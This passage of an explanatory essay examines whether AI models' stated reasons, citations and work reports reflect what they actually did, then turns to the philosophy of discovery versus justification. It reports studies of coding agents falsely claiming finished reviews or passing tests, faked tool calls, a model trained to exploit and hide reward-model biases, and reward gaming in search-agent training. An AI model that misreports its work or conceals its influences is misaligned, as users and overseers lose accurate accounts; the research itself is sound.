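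A broader explanation comes from Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They argue that training rewards a model for a correct final answer but not for basing that answer on its reasoning. To test ways of detecting the problem, they trained a model on puzzles with the answer printed in the prompt. They then measured how much it needed its reasoning:

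necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

Here *p* is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and *q* is the probability without reasoning. Necessity is about 0.91 if *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, and 0 if *p* and *q* are equal.

Necessity fell during training, as Liu and colleagues expected. But the test prompts also contained the answer, so the model could copy it. The experiment shows that the measure can detect unnecessary reasoning, but it doesn't show that training made the model reason backwards on ordinary questions. The formula can also exaggerate how much the answer depended on the reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of an answer from 0.90 to 0.99, necessity is about 0.83, even though the model would very probably have given that answer anyway.

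Experiments have shown that a suggested answer can produce a step in the reasoning, and that steering a model towards an answer can change the reasoning it writes. Training on backward rationales or rewarding correct answers may plausibly lead models to build reasons backwards without a suggested answer or steering, though this has not been shown. Training does seem to matter in some way, since Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models relied most on their reasoning, but the models they compared also differ in other ways. Models may also have learned the habit from human writing, since people often write up a solution after finding the answer.

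A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions and answers, one with reasoning written before the answer was known and the other with reasoning written afterwards. Researchers could then give both copies new questions with hints and see which was more likely to build its reasoning around the hints.

### Does the model know how it reached its answer?

Officers who hide a tip know both how they found the van and what their report leaves out. It is much harder to tell whether a model represents both how it reached its answer and what its explanation leaves out. In the cosine problem, the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku contained the user's 4 and the division by 5, so the model represented at least part of its actual calculation. But a model can use a number without representing that the number came from the user, just as the position of a pair of stockings can influence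 shoppers without their knowing it.

The claim about a calculator is also ambiguous. Someone who made it to deceive would know there was no calculator, but a model might write it only because people often mention a calculator when they give a cosine.

Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for knowing or not knowing an answer. By altering these features, the researchers could make the model act as if it knew something it did not. They are unsure whether the features reflect the model's awareness of its own knowledge or just a guess based on how familiar a name is. In either case, the features concern what the model knows, not how it reached an answer.

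Models can conceal how they reached an answer when researchers set them up to. Ikram and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 both the correct answer and the wrong one, and told it not to reveal that it had searched for a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The model had learned about supposed biases in the software that scores models' answers, such as a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem. Further training taught it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

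Features related to the biases affected what this model wrote. Suppressing them cut the probability that it would begin the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The model therefore represented a real influence on its answers that it had learned not to disclose, much like the officers. The resemblance was weaker when it recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, a bias it had been trained directly to show. Suppressing the features changed its answer to vegetables, but most of the influence favouring chocolate came from elsewhere in the model, so the recommendation seems to have been largely an automatic response learned in training.

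To show that a model conceals how it reached an answer in ordinary use, researchers would need to find an internal representation that the answer came from a hint, and show that this representation affects whether the model mentions the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes establish neither point, since they may only detect whether the hinted option looks right. For models that nobody has trained or told to keep a secret, the evidence so far fits confabulation at least as well as concealment.

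## Citations and reported checks added after the answer

Anyone can open a source that a model cites, and developers can compare a model's account of its work with a log of what it did. Both checks are much easier than tracing a calculation through the model's activations, which few people can inspect. But opening a source doesn't show whether the model used it, because a source can support an answer that the model reached some other way.

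### Correct citations and faithful ones

Many AI systems answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt. The model then writes an answer and marks each statement with the number of a passage. Readers assume that the statement came from that passage.

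But the model may have already learned the answer in training. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine asking for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document says that it is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model might take the answer from the first document and cite it, or it might answer from memory, then search for a document that agrees and cite the same one. The two responses would look identical. If the model matched only the word "Berlin", it might even cite the document about nightlife.

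Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. They call the citation of document *a* for statement *s* faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *a* is among the documents that the system retrieved.
- *a* supports *s*.
- *a* had a causal effect on the model's producing *s*.

A post-rationalised citation fails the last condition because the model produced the statement without using the source. Some systems create such citations by design, writing the answer first and then searching for documents that support it.

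The causal condition is hard to test when a model already knows a fact that it also reads in a document, because deleting the document might not change the answer even if the model had used the document.

### Planting words in another passage

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They added a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, then asked the question again.

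They looked at cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer. The model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time when it was a random one, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode, with nothing about Ledger or the film. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the", four words from the model's answer, to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

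A model might cite an altered passage for some reason other than the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a control that had the same passages but no planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | control)

In their main test, they planted the four words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Deleting the words restores the original prompt, and the model always chose the most probable token, so it would again leave the passage uncited. The control rate is therefore zero by construction. In another version, they swapped in a passage from a different question, so they had to measure the control rate. Without the planted words, the models cited the swapped-in passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

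The control mattered most when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence, so the control rate was 100 per cent. With the words planted, the model cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time, a drop of 10 to 21 percentage points. Without the control, those rates would have looked like frequent post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the statement itself, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, so the same problem may have inflated their 55 per cent, depending on how strictly they matched citations to statements.

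The main test gave these attributable rates for the original Qwen model and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it:

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
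| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The agents were trained by reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers, and none clearly improved on the original model. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a modest improvement. A fall of that size would halve the rate on Natural Questions, and the original rate on RAGTruth was too low to fall that far. The only statistically clear difference was a rise of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth.

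Khan and Bhuyan think training did not help because an agent earns the full reward for a right answer even when it cites the wrong passage. They also gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search, which may have affected the results. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

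### What a moved citation proves

The model's first citation in the Ledger example may still have been faithful. The model may have taken its answer from passage 1 the first time, and changed its citation only because another passage now contained some of the same words. Kang and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic, where planting an error made a model turn its attention away from steps it would normally have used. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model produces its answer. Researchers would have to examine the model's activations to verify this assumption.

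The second citation may not be a fault either. The model's instructions were to use only the numbered passages, and passage 4 now contained part of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing it could count as following instructions, but they have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. It is not very convincing for Ledger, because the planted fragment breaks off before naming a role and passage 1 gives the whole fact. The researchers also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so models may have been responding partly to their position.

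An unchanged citation is also weak evidence that the model relied on the cited passage. A model could answer from memory and then cite the best-matching passage, and four stray words might not change its choice. The planting rate could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of unfaithful citations.

Researchers could instead change the fact in the cited passage, for example by replacing Ledger with another actor. If the model then named the other actor, it would evidently be relying on the passage. If it still named Ledger, it might have used another passage or answered from memory, so the result would not show that it had ignored the cited passage in the original run. The planting test does show that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites.

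### How one model decides to cite

Matching words also seem to matter inside Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to add a citation.

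An early layer seemed to help mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that also appeared in the document. Copying the activations at that word between runs could restore or break the tendency to cite, even though the question was the same in both. Many later components also contributed. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60 per cent of the tendency, though none could produce it alone. The activations at the point where the model wrote its answer were not among the most important. The researchers suggest that a process running alongside the one that produces the answer may determine whether the model cites.

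That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The irrelevant documents seem to have been about other subjects, so a matching name would have been enough to tell the two conditions apart. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder test. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not show that the two processes were separate.

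### Searches and the reasoning around them

Search agents leave a record of their steps that can be examined along with their citations. They write down what they need to know, send a query, read the results, think again, and eventually answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores three links between these steps: whether the query follows from the preceding thought, whether the next thought uses the retrieved text, and whether the answer follows from the last thought. On questions that required several steps, Search-R1 scored 0.82, 0.56 and 0.77 out of 1. It usually searched for what it had said it needed, but often made poor use of what it found.

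Another version of Search-R1, trained with an extra reward for following a set format, answered about as many of these questions correctly but scored only 0.24 for using retrieved text and 0.12 for basing its answer on its last thought. It tended to skip over the documents and search again until it ran out of turns and had to answer.

Xu and colleagues then developed VERITAS, a training method that adds small rewards for these links. Rewarding only the use of retrieved text raised the average score for that link from 0.61 to 0.70 across seven question sets, and raised accuracy from 43.1 to 44.7 per cent. When they applied this reward from the start of training, the score reached 0.77 but accuracy was only 43.3 per cent. They suspect the agent learned to game the reward.

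These scores measure whether pieces of text are consistent with each other. An agent that already knows the answer could write a perfect summary of a retrieved passage without using the passage to reach that answer, and rewarding such summaries might only teach it to write more of them. VERITAS can therefore discourage an agent from visibly ignoring its evidence, but it cannot ensure that the evidence affects the answer.

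### What agents report and what they did

Agents that write software or review documents usually finish with a report to the user. The software that runs them also logs each file they open and each command they run. Researchers can check an agent's report against this log, much as a court judges a government agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files for a task would have fitted into each model's prompt. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the models missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs, they claimed that the review was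 complete, and in another 27.5 per cent they did not mention the missed files.

The researchers planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones had not reliably produced false claims, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work.

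The problem also occurs in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 37 per cent contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used the same collection of sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the text of the test files but never run a test. Another said it had created a request to merge code, but the log contained no command that would have created one. These reports are more like an invented lane change than a real one cited to hide a tip, because the supporting event never happened.

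Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared reports with the plans that agents had stated beforehand. They calculated how much of each report's sequence of actions appeared, in order, in the plan and in the log. When agents had followed their plans, reports tended to match the log better. The further agents had departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plans, with a correlation of 0.55. An agent may describe the orderly procedure it intended instead of the one it followed. The measure is crude because it sorts actions into six types and a typical report contained only four claims.

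Checking claims against a log still requires judgement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to classify whether the log supported claims that simple rules could not match to it. In a sample of 99 claims, the model classified 67 per cent as supported, but a person who checked the same claims found only 36 per cent supported. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's classifications.

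Errors in these reports tend to favour the agent. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. There were no such conflicts in the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

Some agents' final reports omit problems that the agents have already written about. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file replaces trusted software. In 74 per cent of the trials where the file ran, the agent expressed awareness of a risk, yet most final reports did not mention the security problem. One agent claimed that the file had never run, but an independent log recorded 19 executions. An agent that recognises a danger and omits it from its report is more like the officers who hid a tip than like people who cannot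 explain their own choices. The omission might still result from poor summarising.

### Developers' own findings

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. When Smyth and colleagues later tested three GPT-5.6 models, the models' reports were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of incomplete reviews.

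OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, and lists "overclaiming success" among the model's faults. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest rate on OpenAI's chart of misaligned behaviour was about 0.25 per cent of real coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

Anthropic examined 886 internal sessions with its Mythos 5 model. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the findings, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's digest of the same Anthropic document, gives a dishonesty rate of 4.6 per cent on a test of honesty in summarising code, down from 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, about three quarters of the incomplete reviews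 by Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5, were misleading.

These rates differ partly because they have different denominators. OpenAI's rate covers all the coding tasks it sampled, including those the agent finished without trouble, while Smyth and colleagues' figures cover only incomplete reviews. Developers may also count only serious misconduct, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any claim the records did not support.

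### What a log can settle

A log is most useful for refuting a report. If the log shows that an agent never opened a file, the agent cannot have based its conclusion on reading that file. Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported a planted defect only 1.8 per cent of the time when some of the relevant lines had not reached them, and 83.2 per cent of the time when all of them had. Even with all the relevant lines, agents missed about one defect in six.

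| Claim | What a log can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed every file" | Whether text from each file reached the model | Whether the model took it into account |
| "All tests pass" | Whether tests ran and what they printed | Whether they would have caught the fault |
| "The fix is live" | Whether the agent sent the change | Whether it reached the version in use |
| "We refused because of the debts" | Whether the assistant opened the debt figures before it recorded the refusal | Whether the figures affected the decision |

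Several examples from Yang and colleagues involve real checks that did not establish what the agent claimed. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong branch of the code. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt.

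The log also has to be trustworthy, and it is much better evidence if the agent cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

A log might show that the loan assistant looked up the address, recorded a refusal, and only then opened the bank statements. In that case, the financial reasons would have come too late to cause the refusal. But if the address and finances were in the same file, the log would show only that the assistant read the file and refused.

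### If the reader checks the source

A reader who wants to know who played the Joker may not care how the model chose its source. The article about Ledger supports the answer, and anyone can open it to confirm this without trusting the model. A citation used this way is like the published proof of a theorem that a mathematician first guessed. It becomes a retrofitted justification only if the system presents the article as the place where the model found the answer.

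This is a good defence of unused citations for readers who open the source and can judge it. Khan and Bhuyan argue that a reader who checked the moved citation would find the answer's wording there and be falsely reassured, but it was there only because they had planted it. In ordinary use, a reader who opened the plot summary would find nothing about Ledger.

Wallat and colleagues have a better reply. Legal and medical documents can be so complex that readers struggle to tell whether a source supports an answer, so they depend on the system having used it properly. Other readers never open the source and trust an answer more because it has one. Citing a source the system didn't use gives both groups unwarranted confidence, even if the citation is correct.

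Operators have another reason to want faithful citations. Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers refund questions from memory and cites the current policy, which happens to agree. Its citations are correct until the policy changes, but it may then keep giving the old answer. Earlier checks that the policy supported its answers would not have revealed this risk.

An agent's claim to have run a check is harder to defend in this way. If the agent never ran the tests, the code may still work, but no test has shown that it does. Users can run the tests themselves, but they delegated the work to avoid that. Yang and colleagues examined cases where users challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and almost 13 minutes of recorded response and execution time.

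## Whether the origin of a conclusion matters to its justification

A reader who opens a cited source and finds that it supports the answer may not care whether the model used it to reach that answer. Some philosophers similarly think that whether a conclusion is justified doesn't depend on how someone reached it. If they are right, a sound argument justifies a conclusion equally well when its author writes it after reaching the conclusion.

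According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton believed that a proper method of discovery also showed that its findings were secure. In the 19th century, testing a hypothesis by its consequences became more common, and philosophers widely came to accept that a hypothesis's merit did not depend on how anyone had thought of it.

### Reichenbach's tidied account

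The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the distinction its usual names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He called the way a mathematician finds a theorem the context of discovery, and the way the mathematician presents it in public the context of justification.

Reichenbach thought that real thinking was too vague for logical analysis and often skipped steps that a full exposition would need. He wanted philosophers to study a "logical substitute" instead, which he called a rational reconstruction, using Rudolf Carnap's term. It starts and ends where the actual thinking did, but gets from one to the other by justifiable steps. He said that nobody may object to one on the grounds that the thinker did not actually think that way. He even considered a reconstruction in a sense better than actual thinking, because people often feel they understand their own thoughts only when they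 see them set out properly.

Reichenbach also required a reconstruction to correspond to the real thinking, so not every tidy explanation written afterward qualifies. The loan assistant began with the applicant's address and ended with a refusal. A reconstruction could supply the missing steps, perhaps with a premise about default rates in the district, but it could not replace the address with the debt ratio, because the assistant did not start there. Reichenbach was also open about the tidying, whereas the refusal letter presents its reasons as the ones that led to the decision.

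Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, points out that a reconstruction may contain logical errors, and that Reichenbach made criticising it a separate task. She reads him as contrasting two descriptions of a scientist's work, although later philosophers usually take him to be contrasting description with evaluation.

In 1934, Karl Popper had drawn a similar line between questions of fact and questions of validity. He thought a hypothesis could come from anywhere and should be judged by whether it survived serious attempts to refute it. Unlike Popper, Reichenbach believed that observations could support a theory by induction, but neither thought a discoverer's psychology could settle whether a theory was any good.

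People who ignore this advice may commit the genetic fallacy of accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he discovered the structure of benzene in a dream. A critic who dismissed the structure for that reason would be ignoring the chemical evidence for it. But origins are sometimes relevant. If a thermometer is broken, we have good reason to doubt its reading, at least until someone measures the temperature another way. Schiemann notes in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts* that we can distinguish a claim's origin from its validity and still use facts about the origin to assess the validity.

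### Times, processes and questions

Schiemann points out that one can ask whether a claim is valid at any stage of its development, so the distinction between discovery and justification need not be about time. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that philosophers do not usually understand it as temporal. Some critics do, as if scientists first finished a theory and then justified it. That would describe research poorly, because people test half-formed ideas and revise them.

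Other critics take the discovery-justification distinction to separate two kinds of process, inspired guessing, which follows no rules, and testing, which follows rules. Reichenbach encouraged this reading in 1951, when he wrote that no logical rules would allow anyone to build a "discovery machine" to do the creative work of a genius. Norwood Russell Hanson objected in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that scientists have reasons for proposing a hypothesis before they test it. Johannes Kepler, for example, proposed that Mars moves in an ellipse after finding that other curves did not fit the observations. People can judge whether such reasons are good, so discovery is not just a matter for psychologists.

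Thomas Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the distinction between discovery and justification became very problematic when he tried to apply it to how scientists actually gain and accept knowledge. In a 1973 lecture, he complained that philosophers took their examples of good scientific reasons from textbooks, such as Foucault's pendulum, which demonstrated the Earth's rotation in 1851. Kuhn said that no scientist still needed convincing by then, because scientists had made up their minds long before on much more equivocal evidence.

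Foucault's pendulum is good evidence that the Earth rotates, even if it persuaded no astronomer. A textbook can present it as evidence without misleading anyone, but would be giving a retrofitted justification if it said that the pendulum had convinced astronomers. Kuhn objects to philosophers using textbooks to learn how scientists choose between theories. Aufrecht (2010) argues that Kuhn rejected only some versions of the distinction between discovery and justification, and accepted that scientists' thought processes differ from their justifications.

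In *Context of discovery versus context of justification and Thomas Kuhn*, Hoyningen-Huene looked for a version of the distinction between discovery and justification that nobody had attacked, and found it in the difference between describing and evaluating. One can always ask how somebody came to accept a claim and whether the claim is justified. Hanson's and Kuhn's objections leave this version intact, because both questions can apply to the same person at the same moment. Aufrecht doubts that it is the core of every version, since it does not match Reichenbach's own, but agrees that it can be useful. This version also leaves open whether answering one question helps answer the other.

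### The judge's hunch

Lawyers have had the same argument about judges. According to Brozek's *The Legal Mind*, the US judge Joseph Hutcheson left university thinking of a judge's intellect as a "cold logic engine", and changed his mind only after he became a judge. In *Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Hutcheson described studying a case, brooding over it and waiting for a hunch about who should win. In patent cases, for example, he waited for a flash of intuition about whether a device was a real invention or just an improvement on an old one. He looked for reasons to justify the hunch to himself and satisfy his critics only after it came.

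In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), Richard Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge reaches a decision from how the judge justifies it. He argued that dismissing written opinions as a façade because judges decide by hunch confuses the two. He imagined a scientist who writes a thousand chemical combinations on slips of paper, pulls one out of a hat, and announces that it is a vaccine against cancer. The draw is no reason to believe that the vaccine works, but it is also no reason to reject the vaccine if it passes its trials. Likewise, a legal opinion can show that a ruling is correct even if the ruling began as a hunch.

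A hunch may also fail when the judge tries to justify it. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", and then change their decision. When a judge would do that, the ruling depends partly on the reasons in the finished opinion. It does not depend on them in this way if the judge could write a persuasive opinion for either side and would do so whichever way the hunch went.

But people want more from a judge than a correct ruling. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor had convicted a man of possessing alcohol. The mayor received a payment for trying such cases only if he convicted. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that the defendant had a right to an impartial judge however strong the evidence against him. This is compatible with Wasserstrom's distinction, because a judge can reach a legally correct judgment in a way that wrongs the defendant.

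### An argument for ignoring the origin

The case for indifference to when a justification was written rests on three claims:

1. The worth of a justification depends only on how well the evidence supports the conclusion.
2. The reader can judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion.
3. People want nothing else from a justification.

If all three are true, it makes no difference whether the author found the reasons before or after reaching the conclusion.

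Reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so they count its origin, and not only the evidence, as part of its justification. But their view is about whether a person is justified in holding a belief, and they could agree that a written argument is equally strong whoever wrote it. Evidence is also harder to weigh when someone has searched for it selectively. The other two claims depend much more on who is reading and why.

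### A counterexample anyone can check

In some mathematics, a reader can judge almost everything. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he made the announcement in a very casual social media post and had found the counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable 5.

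The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places, so it can be reversed locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

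The counterexample acts on three numbers. If *u* stands for 1 + *xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking this takes only school algebra. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), *u* is −1/2 and the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4.

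The determinant takes longer to work out by hand, but computers have checked that too. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, published a proof in the proof checker Isabelle, dated 20 July. The proof also covers every higher dimension, but not dimension two, where the conjecture remained open. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The determinant of such a map could have had more than a thousand nonconstant terms, and all of them had to vanish.

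We can be certain that the map works without knowing how Fable 5 found it. Any reasons the model gave for its choice, true or false, could not change that certainty.

Mathematicians still wanted to understand the example, and several explained it afterwards. Tao begins by multiplying simple polynomials. A typical cubic has three linear factors, *A*, *B* and *C*, so one can split it into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways: *A* and *BC*, *B* and *AC*, or *C* and *AB*. A map that multiplies the two parts therefore sends three inputs to the same output. If the linear part never shares a root with the quadratic part, a small change cannot turn one split into another, and with a suitable choice of scale the map is still locally reversible. The difficult step is to show that a suitable set of these inputs has the same form as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao does this by calculation,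 and admits that he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why it works.

He calls such explanations retroactive and does not suggest that the model reasoned this way. By September, van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had offered a simpler way to reach a counterexample. Such accounts resemble Reichenbach's reconstructions, since they set out a path that a mathematician could have taken and do not claim that the model took it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026), in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

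Explanations like these are useful for more than confirming the result. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes a geometric picture of the first example and constructs many more from it, including some in four and five dimensions. This required knowing why the map worked, but not how Fable 5 had found it.

### Suggestions that someone else can test

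In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that scientists can often use AI systems they do not understand without weakening their results. Duede's clearest example concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots trained a neural network to predict an algebraic quantity from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. After finding which three measurements most affected its predictions, the mathematicians guessed a formula, found exceptions to it, and proved a corrected version. The proof does not depend on the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the proof.

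Duede's other example is less clear-cut. Geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It achieved an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers then found that three physical quantities, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede says the improved theory stands on its own merits because it fits established physics and predicts better than the old one. But matching the network's predictions is evidence about earthquakes only if those predictions are right. Researchers therefore have to test the new theory against real aftershocks, and those tests will never be as conclusive as a proof.

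Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in itself, or when people base important decisions on it, as in medical diagnosis. In *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2026, first posted in 2025), Rathkopf questions whether discovery and justification separate so neatly. Even before large-scale tests, the developers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had theoretical reasons to expect it to produce plausible structures. Such reasons both guide research and support its results.

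Rathkopf also explains how scientists can rely on a system that sometimes makes things up. AlphaFold 3 may give a compact shape to a protein segment that has no stable shape. To limit the harm from such errors, the system produces many candidate structures and ranks them, partly with a component trained to predict errors and partly with rules based on chemistry, such as a penalty for overlapping atoms. It also marks the low-confidence parts of the chosen structure. Its developers tested the ranking and the confidence scores on proteins not used in training. Rathkopf concludes that people should judge the reliability of the whole workflow, not just the model.

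On this view, the origin of a result matters to its justification, and the relevant origin is the procedure that produced and checked it. Scientists don't need to know why the model produced a particular false shape if the procedure usually catches such errors. Rathkopf adds that they can build such a procedure only where they already know a lot about the subject.

### Advice the reader cannot check

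Suppose an AI system advises a patient against an operation, citing the size of the tumour, the patient's age and a clinical trial. The patient can confirm the age and perhaps find the trial, but cannot tell whether the people in the trial were similar enough for its results to apply, or how much weight it deserves. The claim that the reader can judge the evidence is false for this patient, though it may be true for a surgeon who reads the same advice.

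Without a surgeon, the patient has to trust the system much as people trust an expert's word, so it matters how the system arrived at its reasons. If it would have argued just as convincingly for the operation had it leaned that way, the patient can learn nothing from how convincing its case sounds. If it worked out its advice from the medical facts, and usually reasons well from such facts, the patient has some reason to follow the advice.

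People often accept human experts' explanations without being able to check them. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, attributes this to social pressures. Experts who give unreliable explanations lose credibility, institutions can punish misconduct, and colleagues can ask probing questions. Mo argues that AI agents have no reputation to lose and face no punishment, and that their answers to questions may not reflect how they actually worked.

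Mo therefore wants research agents to work in ways that people can observe. Software would automatically record what an agent did, which data supported each conclusion and which experiment tested each hypothesis. People would review the most important claims most closely, and a named person would be responsible for checking each AI contribution. Mo draws on Reichenbach's distinction and does not ask anyone to trace the actual thinking behind a discovery. Nobody would have to interpret the model's activations if people could follow the evidence for its conclusions.

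The best support for this proposal comes from a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues, which Mo describes. They examined two AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. The systems' faults included choosing favourable tests and letting test data leak into training. These faults were visible in the logs and code but easy to miss in the finished paper. A reader who missed them would misjudge the evidence, even though the paper seemed to contain everything needed to judge it.

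Reputation protects readers less well than Mo suggests. Experts can lose standing when their claims turn out to be false, but few people can find out whether an expert has misstated their reasons. In the experiments with switched photographs, people sincerely explained choices they had never made. Logs also often cannot show whether an agent's stated reasons were its real ones, though they can reveal leaked data. Mo acknowledges other drawbacks, including privacy risks, extra work for small research groups, and the possibility that researchers may explore less freely if they expect others to examine their unfinished ideas.

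### When people need the real route

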